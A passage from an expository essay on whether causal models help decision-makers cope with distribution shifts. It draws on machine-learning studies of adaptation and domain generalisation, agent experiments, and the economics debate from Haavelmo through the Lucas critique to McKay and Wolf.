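The first row is an example of a general result. When a cause and its effect each have $K$ possible values and an intervention changes the cause, the anticausal model's squared distance is at least $K$ times the causal model's. By Bayes' rule, a rise in prevalence adds the same amount to the log-odds of illness whether or not a patient has the symptom, so the anticausal model has to learn the same change twice, as well as the new share of patients with the symptom.

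When the intervention changes the effect, either model can have the advantage. Le Priol and colleagues considered interventions that make the effect independent of the cause, as in the last two rows. Both models must then unlearn the link between disease and symptom, but the causal model has to learn the symptom's new rate separately for ill and well patients, while the anticausal model stores a single overall rate. In Town A, the causal model is closer to its target if the new rate is between about 45% and 77%, and the anticausal model is closer otherwise.

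The researchers also ran simulations with 20 values per variable. When they drew each mechanism uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was ahead on average over an equal mix of the two kinds of change. With sparser distributions, the causal model had a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. The results for normally distributed variables were similar. The conjecture is therefore false in general, though it holds for one important kind of shift.

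*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) later added a third variable, such as race or gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. When only this variable's distribution changed, neither model had an advantage. Changes to the cause again favoured the causal model by a factor of at least $K$, but changes to the effect favoured it only under certain conditions.

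Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. Their models used the same neural network architecture to predict each variable from others, but differed in how they were trained and in which variables they could use. Models that used only direct causes adapted fastest when data were scarce, especially if the causal graph had few arrows. This is better evidence for the conjecture than the two-variable cases, but it comes from artificial data without hidden common causes. One of the methods tested retrains only the part of the model that the intervention affected, so the learner must first know or predict which part that is.

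All four studies measure how well a model fits the new data, which can be a poor guide to how well a decision-maker copes with the change. When prevalence rises from 30% to 50%, the anticausal model needs more adjustment to fit the new data. But the clinic's old rule is still the best policy, and both models yield it even before they are updated, so the anticausal model's slower adaptation does not make the clinic's decisions worse.

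### An experiment that would decide between the views

A better test would measure agents' total regret from an unannounced shift until their policies are right again. In Town A, researchers could train agents on some episodes in which only the prevalence changes and others in which only the symptom rate among well patients changes. They could then change both at once, which the agents would not have seen in training.

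Researchers should compare at least three agents with the same data and the same access to diagnostic tests. The first would have the causal graph and a belief about each mechanism, the second a belief over a list of complete environments, and the third only a trained memory. If the first agent had much lower regret than the others after the combined shift, this would support the view that causal structure helps to identify unfamiliar changes. If the third agent did as well as the first, researchers could check whether its memory represents the two mechanisms separately. If the memory did not, something less than a causal model would be enough for shifts of this kind.

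The experiment would also have to vary the price and delay of diagnoses. When diagnoses are cheap and quick, all three agents may recover before the differences between them matter. It should also include shifts that make the symptom independent of the disease, because Le Priol and colleagues found that a causal model can be slower to adapt to these.

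## What shifts occur in practice, and whether causal models help

In the experiments on adaptation speed, researchers chose the shifts themselves, usually by replacing a single mechanism. Richens and Everitt's theorem also relies on strong, local changes, such as giving every patient a symptom. If real shifts are like this, a causal model helps separate outdated knowledge from knowledge that still holds. Otherwise, even a correct causal model could have little practical value.

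### A few large changes or many small ones

Schölkopf and colleagues proposed that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms while the rest stay the same (the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*). *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) cites several works that model differences between domains this way.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler argue instead, in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024), that many real shifts are *dense*, meaning they come from numerous small, random changes in the population and its surroundings. For example, a clinic in the next city may have slightly older patients, different housing nearby and nurses who record symptoms a little differently.

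The clinic example shows how this affects a causal model. Suppose small changes of many kinds move 2% of patients between the four combinations of disease and symptom. The first three rows of the table give the probabilities in the causal model, and the last three give those in the anticausal model.

| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Symptom among the ill | 80.0% | 78.0% |
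| Symptom among the well | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Patients with the symptom | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Ill among those with the symptom | 63.2% | 59.7% |
| Ill among those without it | 9.7% | 10.6% |

Every probability in both models has changed, so knowing the causal direction doesn't tell the clinic which ones it can keep. But the clinic doesn't need to update either model, because its old rule is still the best policy, though it now earns 0.075 per patient instead of 0.10. The earlier safety margin guarantees that the rule is still best without any causal knowledge, because it covers every shift that moves at most 2.5% of patients.

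Data from many places also help more when shifts are dense. Suppose the rate of illness among patients with the symptom varies randomly between cities, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a clinic in a new city relies on the rate from one other city, it will typically be wrong by about 7 points. If it uses the average of 25 cities, the typical error falls to about 5 points, which is how far the new city's own rate typically is from the average. Averaging would help much less if one large change had affected only the new city.

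Whether a shift is sparse depends partly on which variables the model includes. If a clinic moves to a poorer area, its patients' diet, smoking, housing and use of health care may all change. A model might need four new mechanisms to represent this, or only one if it includes poverty. This makes the hypothesis that shifts are sparse hard to test, since its defenders can always attribute a dense shift to a missing variable. A decision-maker who cannot measure that variable still faces a dense shift.

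The WhyShift benchmark (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023) provides some evidence about real shifts. It covers natural shifts in five tabular datasets, tested with more than 86,000 model configurations. The most common shift was in the relation between the features and the outcome, rather than just in how common different features were. This is a problem for methods that assume that relation is fixed, but it doesn't settle whether shifts are sparse or dense. For example, a fall in prevalence changes only one of the clinic's mechanisms, yet it lowers the rate of illness among patients with the symptom, as the dense shift in the table does.

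### Predicting from causes alone

If causal mechanisms are stable, a predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should perform better in new settings than one that uses every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, they trained models to predict whether people have high or low incomes in most of the United States, then tested them in New England. In another, they trained models to predict high blood pressure, then tested them on people who are overweight or obese.

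The researchers classified the features using published studies, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. *Arguably causal* features also include those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them. For diabetes, the causal features include sex, education and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anticausal, since diabetes makes it more likely. Only 4 of the 25 features in the diabetes task count as causal, and only 5 of the 7,491 in the task of predicting deaths in hospital.

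In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. Using only causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains for models with all the features than for models with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

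Nastl and Hardt also identified anticausal features in five tasks. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in every task, although on their own they predicted no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even in the old domains.

The researchers also tried methods designed to find causes or invariant relations. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where they tried it. It usually returned none, which the theory of the method allows.

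Nastl and Hardt conclude that common tabular datasets are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, but they don't claim to have refuted the theory. They think supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where these methods succeed. They also suggest why using all the features might work so well. If domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. For the same reason, a clinic that sees everything relevant can keep its policy.

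This explanation is compatible with WhyShift when success is measured by accuracy, even though WhyShift found that the relation between features and outcome often changes. The most accurate model predicts whichever outcome is more likely, so a change matters only if it moves a probability past 50%, as with the clinic's rule. This threshold also hurts weak predictors. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone, which is the best they can do if those features never raise the probability of the rarer outcome above 50%.

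### Misclassified features, hidden causes and mild shifts

One objection is that the wrong features may have been labelled causal. Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassifying a single feature could explain their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the features. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the exceptions don't support using only causal features.

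In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. The original study had plotted how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. In those plots, the relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal features were either misclassified or affected by hidden common causes. If so, the original study didn't test what happens when causal mechanisms stay the same.

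Another possible explanation is that the outcome's relation to any one of its direct causes may change, since the theory implies stability only for its relation to *all* of them together. If age and smoking both affect a disease, and smoking becomes less common, the rate of disease at each age will fall even though the disease's mechanism is the same. A large change in one feature's relation to the outcome therefore doesn't show that the feature was misclassified, though using that feature alone would be risky.

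Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one feature has a stable effect on the outcome and several others have effects that reverse in the new domain. A model with only the stable feature does better when the effects reverse, but a model with all the features does better when they don't. They call the unstable features non-causal, but their equation calculates the outcome from these features, which makes them causes in the sense used here. The simulation therefore supports using stable features, whether or not they are causes.

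A worked example in Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows how large a shift has to be before it pays to drop an unstable feature. The outcome $Y$ has two causes and two symptoms:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3 + t, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

The noise terms $U$ have mean 0 and variance 1. In the old domain, $t = 0$. In the new one, $X_3$ is higher by $t$ for the same value of $Y$, and both causes are higher by $t$ on average. $X_4$ depends on $Y$ as before. The table shows the average squared error in the new domain for models trained in the old one.

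| Features used | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, $X_1$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all four features is best until $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22. Above that, dropping only the unstable symptom is best. Using just the causes is never best, and it beats using all four features only when $t$ is above about 2.45, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise in the symptom.

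The first row shows what can happen when a method finds only some of the causes. If the training domains differ only in $X_1$, invariant causal prediction returns $X_1$ alone. This variable is a true cause, as the method guarantees, but the error grows without limit because the other cause also shifts.

Leaving out useful features can also increase prediction error even without any shift. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, studied this with 3,450 simulated tasks in which the training and test data came from the same causal graph. An outcome's Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. It consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Giving a model the correct set lowered its typical error by 35% for ridge regression,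 a simple linear method, but by only 4% for XGBoost, a widely used method that already does much of its own feature selection.

These gains mostly disappeared when an algorithm had to discover the set from data. With 200 features, the most reliable algorithm improved ridge regression's predictions in 98.9% of tasks, but it improved the predictions of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables, in only 37.4%. In these tests, missing a useful feature hurt predictions more than including a redundant one, because a redundant feature mainly adds noise that shrinks as the data grow, while the loss from a missing feature remains. These results concern prediction in a fixed environment, but they help explain why a short list of causes rarely predicts as well as all the features together.

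### Invariance methods against plain pooled training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a similar pattern in images in 2020. On DomainBed, their set of image tasks for comparing methods that aim to generalise to new domains, no such method consistently beat plain training on the pooled data from all domains. Nastl and Hardt report that Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data in 2023.

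Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposed a causally motivated method and reported that it matched other leading methods on average accuracy and beat all of them on worst-domain accuracy. Worst-domain accuracy is the fairer test, since invariance is meant to protect against bad cases. However, the method's own developers ran the comparison, and a handful of test domains may not include a severe shift. Machlanski and colleagues, citing work by Salaudeen and colleagues, make the related point that the shift in a dataset may be too small to remove the advantage of an unstable feature.

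Kostin and colleagues offer two reasons why plain training often performs better. The available domains usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even the correct invariant features may predict poorly in a new domain. They therefore consider a decision-maker with a lot of old data and a few labelled examples from the new domain. Causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate models, and the new examples help choose between them.

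If the errors of two candidates differ by $\Delta$, reliably choosing the better one takes a number of new examples roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, and no method can do fundamentally better. In the example with two symptoms, the errors of the model with all the features and the model without the unstable symptom differ by 0.83 when $t = 3$, but by only 0.02 when $t = 1.3$. Choosing correctly takes about 40 times as many examples in the second case, though a wrong choice adds much less error.

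Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when a few examples are enough to reject the model that has failed. The guarantee covers linear models and requires a minimum number of new examples, which grows with the number of features. It doesn't require the candidates to come from causal reasoning, so an equally good list produced by guessing would work just as well.

### When a prediction becomes a decision

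Most of this evidence concerns predictions that don't affect the outcome. Such a prediction is an unmediated decision whose utility is its accuracy, so the results bear on decisions of this kind, but they are a poor guide to decisions that affect the outcome.

Nastl and Hardt describe a case that shows the difference. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to identify low-risk patients who could be treated safely at home. Later researchers pointed out a problem with patients who had a history of asthma. Hospitals sent these patients to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

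Suppose that, without intensive care, 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care cuts the risk of death to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If hospitals send only the patients with asthma to intensive care, 5% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. A model that predicts a low risk for patients with asthma is accurate in every hospital that follows this practice, so testing it at other such hospitals would reveal no fault. But if doctors relied on the model to send patients with asthma home, the death rate among those patients would rise from 5% to 20%.

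Restricting the model to causes wouldn't solve the problem, because asthma does affect the risk of death. The doctors need to know the effect of intensive care on patients with asthma. A model of that effect is a causal model of the decision, which is quite different from a predictor that uses only causal features. Nastl and Hardt tested only the latter.

The example also contains a mechanism shift that would occur even within the same city. In the records, treatment depended on the hospitals' practice, and a new policy replaces that mechanism once doctors follow it. This happens whenever people use records of past decisions to change how they decide. If the records include everything that affected both the decisions and the outcomes, and enough variation in treatment, a decision-maker can estimate the treatment's effects from them. Otherwise, even very accurate predictions may be misleading.

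### An agent that learned to ignore a light

Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, tested whether learning a causal model makes an agent more robust. In their example, an agent pulls a lever to open a door. A light goes on when the door is open, but the reward depends only on the door. In their simulation, the door's state is a number $X$ and the light's is $Z$, which equals $X$ plus noise. The agent sees both $X$ and $Z$, and its action affects $X$. The reward is highest when $X$ is zero.

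The researchers compared three agents. One learned its policy directly from experience, without a model. Another learned a model that predicts the next state and reward, then practised on experience simulated by this model. The third, the causal agent, did the same, but first used statistical independence tests to work out which variables affect which, and fitted a separate mechanism for each. After training, they tested the agents in the original environment and in two altered ones. In one, the light was broken and $Z$ was always 0. In the other, the light was reversed, so $Z$ was $-X$ plus noise.

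The causal agent earned an average reward of 19.06 per episode in the original environment and 19.05 with the broken light. The reward of the agent without a model fell from 18.61 to 17.64 with the broken light and to 9.61 with the reversed light. For the agent with an ordinary predictive model, it fell from 18.64 to 16.96 and then to 1.30. This agent had wrongly learned that the light affects the reward, so its simulated practice reinforced the mistake.

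The experiment shows that agents can come to rely on an irrelevant observation and that causal discovery can prevent this. But the best policy stayed the same in both altered environments, because it depends only on $X$, whose relation to the action and the reward never changed. The causal agent succeeded by learning a policy that didn't have to change, so the result supports invariant policies at least as much as it supports causal models. An agent without a causal model would also have been safe if its designers had left the light out of its observations. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is much easier to ensure in a simulation with two state variables than in a hospital.

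### Language-model agents with several tools

Many AI agents built on language models operate separate tools, such as one for payments and another for deliveries. Song and Cai's May 2027 conference paper, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, considers what such agents need to know about how an action in one part of the system affects the others.

The difficulty is the same as with the pneumonia records. Suppose staff at a shop enter a payment only after checking that the item is in stock. In the records, shipments follow payments, but an agent that enters a payment for an out-of-stock item won't cause a shipment. Song and Cai prove that a model can fit such records perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of the agent's own actions, and that more records of the same kind won't correct it.

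A causal model avoids this error but may have others, because it combines separately learned mechanisms that are each slightly wrong. Song and Cai give a sufficient condition for the causal model to predict better. If each part of the system has a state that is a single number and all effects are linear, the condition is

$$(T_k b)^2 > \varepsilon \Big( \sum_v |T_v| \Big)^2$$

Here $b$ is the error that the hidden cause produces in the part $k$ where the agent acts, $T_v$ is the total effect of part $v$ on the quantity to be predicted, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average squared error of any learned mechanism. Suppose all the effects are 1, $b$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.01 times the square of the number of parts involved, so the condition holds for up to four parts. With five or more, the causal model may still be better, but the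 theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The agent must also have found all the links between the parts. In Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, the agent acts on one part and checks whether another responds. Their theorem shows that the chance of missing a link falls exponentially with the number of checks, but it doesn't bound the number of false links.

In simulations, the advantage of the causal model grew with the strength of the hidden cause. Without a hidden cause, the model fitted to the records had about the same average squared error as the true causal model (0.043 versus 0.040). With a strong hidden cause, the fitted model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed at 0.040. The gap was smaller when the recorded actions revealed more about the hidden cause.

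Song and Cai also tested language-model agents on household tasks described in text and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the environment | 42 | 38 | 18 |
| Model based on recorded sequences | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| Given the true causal structure | 43 | 52 | 24 |
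| CausalCompose | 50 | 55 | 39 |

CausalCompose did best in all three settings, but its causal structure can't fully explain this, because agents that received the true structure did worse. CausalCompose also checks each proposed action before taking it, compares the result with its prediction and uses the difference in its next decision. In a separate customer service test, highlighting the current goal without changing the structure raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75%. Most of the agent results have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai advise treating them as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

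Unlike the studies of prediction, these agent tests are directly relevant to decisions, but they measure how well agents plan in environments whose rules stay the same. They don't show how an agent copes when a tool starts to work differently. Yamin and colleagues did change the effects of actions by swapping the controls in a maze, but they were studying memory, and none of their agents had a causal graph.

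### Experiments with changes that matter

A more informative version of the light experiment would change the effect of the agent's action on $X$, such as by reversing it. The old policy would then push the door the wrong way, so every agent would need a new policy. The causal agent would have to replace only one mechanism, so it should recover faster if its structure is useful for adaptation. If an ordinary predictive model recovered just as quickly, the causal agent's earlier success would seem to have come only from ignoring the light.

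The same approach would work for agents with tools. Researchers could change one rule in the simulated shop, such as whether cancelling an order automatically issues a refund, and give every agent the same notice. In another condition, they could make many small changes that together reduce the old policy's success by the same amount. Every agent should have the same action checks and goal reminders, so that their effects aren't mistaken for the effect of the causal structure. If causal models helped after the single change but not after the many small ones, their practical value would depend on how often real shifts are sparse.

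For medicine, the most useful data would come from trials that randomly assigned treatments at many hospitals. Researchers could choose policies using data from all but one hospital, then estimate how well each would have done at the hospital left out. Random assignment allows this because the outcomes of patients who happened to receive the treatment a policy recommends give a fair estimate of how that policy would perform. Researchers should compare a policy based on all the features, one based on invariant features and one based on a causal model, each with and without a few results from the hospital left out. They should also measure which mechanisms differ between hospitals and by how much. If the policy based on all the features had the lowest regret even at hospitals where one mechanism differed sharply, Nastl and Hardt's finding would extend from prediction to treatment.

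## How much structure a policy-maker needs: the dispute in economics

A government can rarely test a new tax or interest-rate rule in randomly chosen economies before adopting it. It has to predict the effects from data collected under the old policy, and economists have argued since the 1940s about how much causal knowledge this requires.

### From Haavelmo's car to Marschak's monopolist

In 1944, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the problem with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure how the car's speed depends on the position of the pedal, and this relation is all the driver needs to reach a chosen speed. But the relation may fail if part of the engine changes. Haavelmo called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it survives changes in other relations. The physical laws that govern the engine's parts are highly autonomous, while the relation between pedal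 and speed is not. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and modularity is the ideal case.

Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that the knowledge a decision requires depends on which changes are being considered. Always looking for the most autonomous relations, as Haavelmo's example seems to imply a decision-maker should, can therefore waste effort, in his view. He used the example of a monopolist who faces a tax, and a version with numbers shows why.

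Suppose a firm is the only seller of a good. It can sell $q$ units at a price of $p = 10 - q$, and each unit costs 2 to make. Its profit is

$$(10 - q)\,q - 2q = 8q - q^2$$

which is highest at an output of 4. The government then introduces a tax.

| Tax | Profit after tax | Best output | What the firm must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8q - q^2$ | 4 | That 4 is best |
| 25% of profit | $6q - 0.75q^2$ | 4 | That 4 was best before |
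| 2 per unit | $6q - q^2$ | 3 | The old profit curve |
| 25% of revenue | $5.5q - 0.75q^2$ | 3.67 | Demand and cost separately |

To account for the per-unit tax, the firm only has to subtract $2q$ from its old profit curve, which it can learn from records of output and profit. The revenue tax is harder to account for because it takes a quarter of the firm's revenue but does not change its costs. A firm that wrongly believes the demand intercept is 8 and the unit cost is 0 still has the right old profit curve, since $(8 - q)\,q$ is also $8q - q^2$. But it would calculate its profit under the revenue tax as $0.75(8-q)\,q$, and so keep its output at 4.

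At a rate of 25%, this mistake costs the firm less than 1% of its profit. At 60%, the best output is 2.5, which earns a profit of 2.5, while an output of 4 earns only 1.6. At 80%, the firm should stop producing, and an output of 4 would lose 3.2.

The firm can easily avoid the mistake by looking at its price as well as its profit. At an output of 4, the price is 6, whereas the wrong belief implies a price of 4. If the rate of the revenue tax had varied in the past, the firm could have estimated profit directly as a function of output and the tax rate, without any theory of demand and cost. Past variation in a policy can therefore substitute for some knowledge of how the policy works, an idea economists returned to much later.

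Economists call a relation *structural* if it stays the same when policy changes. Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1962 that a relation can be structural only relative to a class of changes. The monopolist's old profit curve, for example, is structural for taxes per unit but not for taxes on revenue. The demand curve is structural for both, but it would shift if a competitor entered the market. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, adds that whether a relation is structural does not depend on its mathematical form or on the method used to estimate it.

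Haavelmo, Marschak and Hurwicz were associated with the Cowles Commission, an American research group. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts the role of causal knowledge in forecasting the effects of untried policies among the main things that twentieth-century econometrics clarified. The three economists' work also matters when applying Richens and Everitt's theorem to policy, because a policy-maker usually considers far fewer changes than the theorem requires an agent to handle.

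### The Lucas critique

If the government in the monopolist example has watched the firm produce 4 units every year, it may expect a tax of 2 per unit to raise 8. But the firm cuts its output to 3, so the tax raises only 6. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas based a far-reaching criticism on this kind of error and credited Marschak and others with anticipating much of the criticism.

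His target was the large statistical models that economists then used to compare policies. These models contained equations for how much people consume, how much firms invest and how wages change. Economists estimated the equations from past data and assumed they would stay the same under a new policy. But the equations describe people's decisions, and the best decision often depends on what the government will do next. A new policy therefore changes the equations. In symbols, the economy develops according to

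$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy at time $t$, $x_t$ contains the policy variables, such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance. The parameters $\theta$ describe people's behaviour, and $\lambda$ describes the rule that the government follows. The older models treated $\theta$ as fixed. This is the same exception to modularity as in the mechanised graphs.

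Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. He attributed this partly to forecasters' habit of adjusting an equation whenever its recent errors ran in one direction, much as the heating controller adjusts its setting. Such corrections help keep short-run forecasts accurate, but they don't help a government compare policies it hasn't tried.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But governments often use these credits to fight recessions, when the purpose is to persuade firms to invest before the credit expires.

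Suppose a machine costs 1, the credit this year is $c_0$, and firms expect a credit of $c_1$ next year. A firm that buys a machine now pays $1 - c_0$. If the annual cost of capital is $r$, this amounts to $(1+r)(1-c_0)$ after a year. By then a share $d$ of the machine has worn out. The rest is worth only what it would cost to buy new, which is $(1-d)(1-c_1)$. The cost of using the machine for a year is therefore

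$$(1+r)(1-c_0) - (1-d)(1-c_1)$$

In Lucas's model, the capital firms want rises in proportion to any fall in this cost. We can leave out the tax on profits because it scales all the effects equally. The table uses his figures of 14% for $r$ and 15% for $d$, with a credit of 10%.

| How firms expect the credit to behave | Cost in a year without it | Cost in a year with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
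| Unexpected, then permanent | 0.290 | 0.261 | 0.029 |
| Lasts one year, then absent for five on average | 0.307 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| Comes every other year | 0.375 | 0.176 | 0.199 |

A permanent credit makes new machines cheaper, but it also lowers the value of the machine a year later, so most of the gain disappears. A firm that buys during a temporary credit keeps nearly all of the gain. Switching on the credit therefore has about 4.5 times as large an effect in the second row as in the first, and about 7 times as large in the third. These ratios assume that firms adjust their capital fully within a year, and Lucas expected the 4.5 to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

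Much of the larger effect comes from firms changing when they invest. In the second row, firms invest less in years without the credit, because a machine bought then will lose value if the credit arrives the following year. Averaged over all years, the cost falls only from 0.290 to 0.285. An economist who looked only at years with the credit would greatly overestimate how much capital the policy adds in the long run.

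Lucas proposed that economists compare policy rules that people know and understand, and estimate how behaviour depends on the rule. He thought economists could not predict how people would respond to an unannounced series of one-off decisions, because nobody can tell how people will interpret it. He concluded that governments must tell citizens what rule they are following if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

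### How much the critique matters in practice

The argument shows that estimated relations can change with policy, but not by how much. A small change in the rule may have little effect. If the credit in the second row had a one in ten chance of continuing for another year, the difference in cost would fall from 0.131 to 0.123. Firms' response would change by about 6%, which would be hard to detect in a few decades of noisy data.

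Glenn Rudebusch found something similar for American monetary policy in 2005. The Federal Reserve appeared to have changed how it set interest rates, yet statistical tests often found no change in the estimated relations between interest rates, output and inflation. Rudebusch showed that this result is consistent with Lucas's critique, because in plausible models with forward-looking people, policy shifts of the size that had occurred would alter those relations only slightly. In a 2001 study, Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique was correct. Its effects were large enough to matter, but a standard test often missed them in samples of realistic length. The failure to find instability is therefore weak evidence that the critique is unimportant, especially for policy changes larger than those in the data.

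If Lucas was right, forward-looking models, which represent people's expectations, should remain stable when policy changes, while backward-looking models, which use only past values, should not. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested this. In 2003, they reported that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking ones that fitted the data better. They had shown in 2002 that a common class of forward-looking models predicts sudden jumps where the data show gradual responses. These results are consistent with the critique, which implies only that a *correct* model of people's decisions would survive a change in policy. But a policy-maker can't assume that a model will remain stable when policy changes just because it is forward-looking.

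### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

Economists who accepted the critique usually modelled people's aims and constraints, then calculated how people would behave under each policy. Others wanted to rely less on such models and more on *policy shocks*, surprise departures from the usual policy rule. If a central bank raises interest rates for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, economists can estimate the effect from what happens next.

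In 1995, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed imitating a new policy rule by adding a new surprise every period. In the tax credit example, this means treating a permanent credit as a series of one-year credits, each of which firms expect to be the last. The cost of using a machine would then fall by 0.114 every year instead of 0.029, so the method would overestimate the effect almost fourfold. The general problem, as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains, is that people who look ahead would notice the pattern in the surprises and change their behaviour. A defence that goes back to Eric Leeper and Zha is that the method may still work for small interventions, because the public would take a long time to realise that policy had changed.

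McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, solve the problem by combining several kinds of surprise at the start. Suppose an economist has measured two effects in the tax credit example:

- A surprise credit of 10% for this year only lowers this year's cost by 0.114.
- An announcement that there will be a 10% credit next year, but none this year, raises this year's cost by 0.085, because firms would rather wait.

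Together, the two surprises lower the cost by 0.029, which is exactly the effect of a permanent credit this year. The economist would observe investment rather than this cost, but the same addition works for anything that changes in proportion to the cost. The addition doesn't require knowing the cost of capital, the rate of wear or how firms make their decisions. To predict later years, the economist also needs the effects of announcements about credits further ahead.

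The same method works for a rule that responds to events. Suppose that after a rise in oil prices, inflation is 2 points higher than normal and the central bank raises its interest rate by 2 points. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had raised the rate by 1.5 points for every point of inflation. Past surprises show that each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.25 points. If everything happens in one period, the surprise $\nu$ that imitates the new rule satisfies

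$$2 + \nu = 1.5\,(2 - 0.25\nu)$$

so $\nu$ is about 0.73. Under the new rule, the interest rate would have risen by 2.73 points and inflation by 1.82.

If the effects last for many periods, the equation becomes

$$\mathbf{i} + \Theta_i\,\boldsymbol{\nu} = \phi\,(\boldsymbol{\pi} + \Theta_\pi\,\boldsymbol{\nu})$$

Here $\mathbf{i}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ are the paths of the interest rate and inflation under the old rule, and $\phi$ is the strength of the new rule's response. (Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ means inflation, not a policy.) The vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ contains one surprise for the present and one for each future period, and people learn about all of them at the start. The matrices $\Theta_i$ and $\Theta_\pi$ contain the effects of these surprises on the two paths. McKay and Wolf prove that the solution gives the correct outcome under the new rule if each rule leads to a unique equilibrium,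 the relations describing everyone except the policy-maker are linear, and policy affects people's behaviour only through the present and expected future values of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate.

This second condition answers Lucas's objection that a new rule changes what people expect, and so how they behave. If people care only about the expected path of interest rates, it doesn't matter to them whether that path comes from a new rule or from announced departures from the old one. The right combination of surprises therefore changes their expectations and behaviour just as the new rule would.

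McKay and Wolf show that many standard models meet the condition, including some where households differ in wealth and some where people's expectations aren't fully rational. But the condition is still an assumption about causes, and the effects of past surprises can't establish it by themselves. So *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes this kind of equivalence between surprises and rules as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". In Hurwicz's terms, the measured effects of policy shocks are structural for a certain class of rule changes.

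The condition fails if people treat policy as a source of information. Suppose firms see a tax credit as a sign that the government expects a recession. How strongly they react then depends on how often the government has offered credits before past recessions, which is part of the rule. McKay and Wolf give a 1972 model by Lucas as an example of this problem, and his 1976 paper contains a similar one. In that model, sellers see the price of their own product but can't tell whether it has risen because of local demand or because all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they attribute the rise to local demand, and the share they attribute to it is

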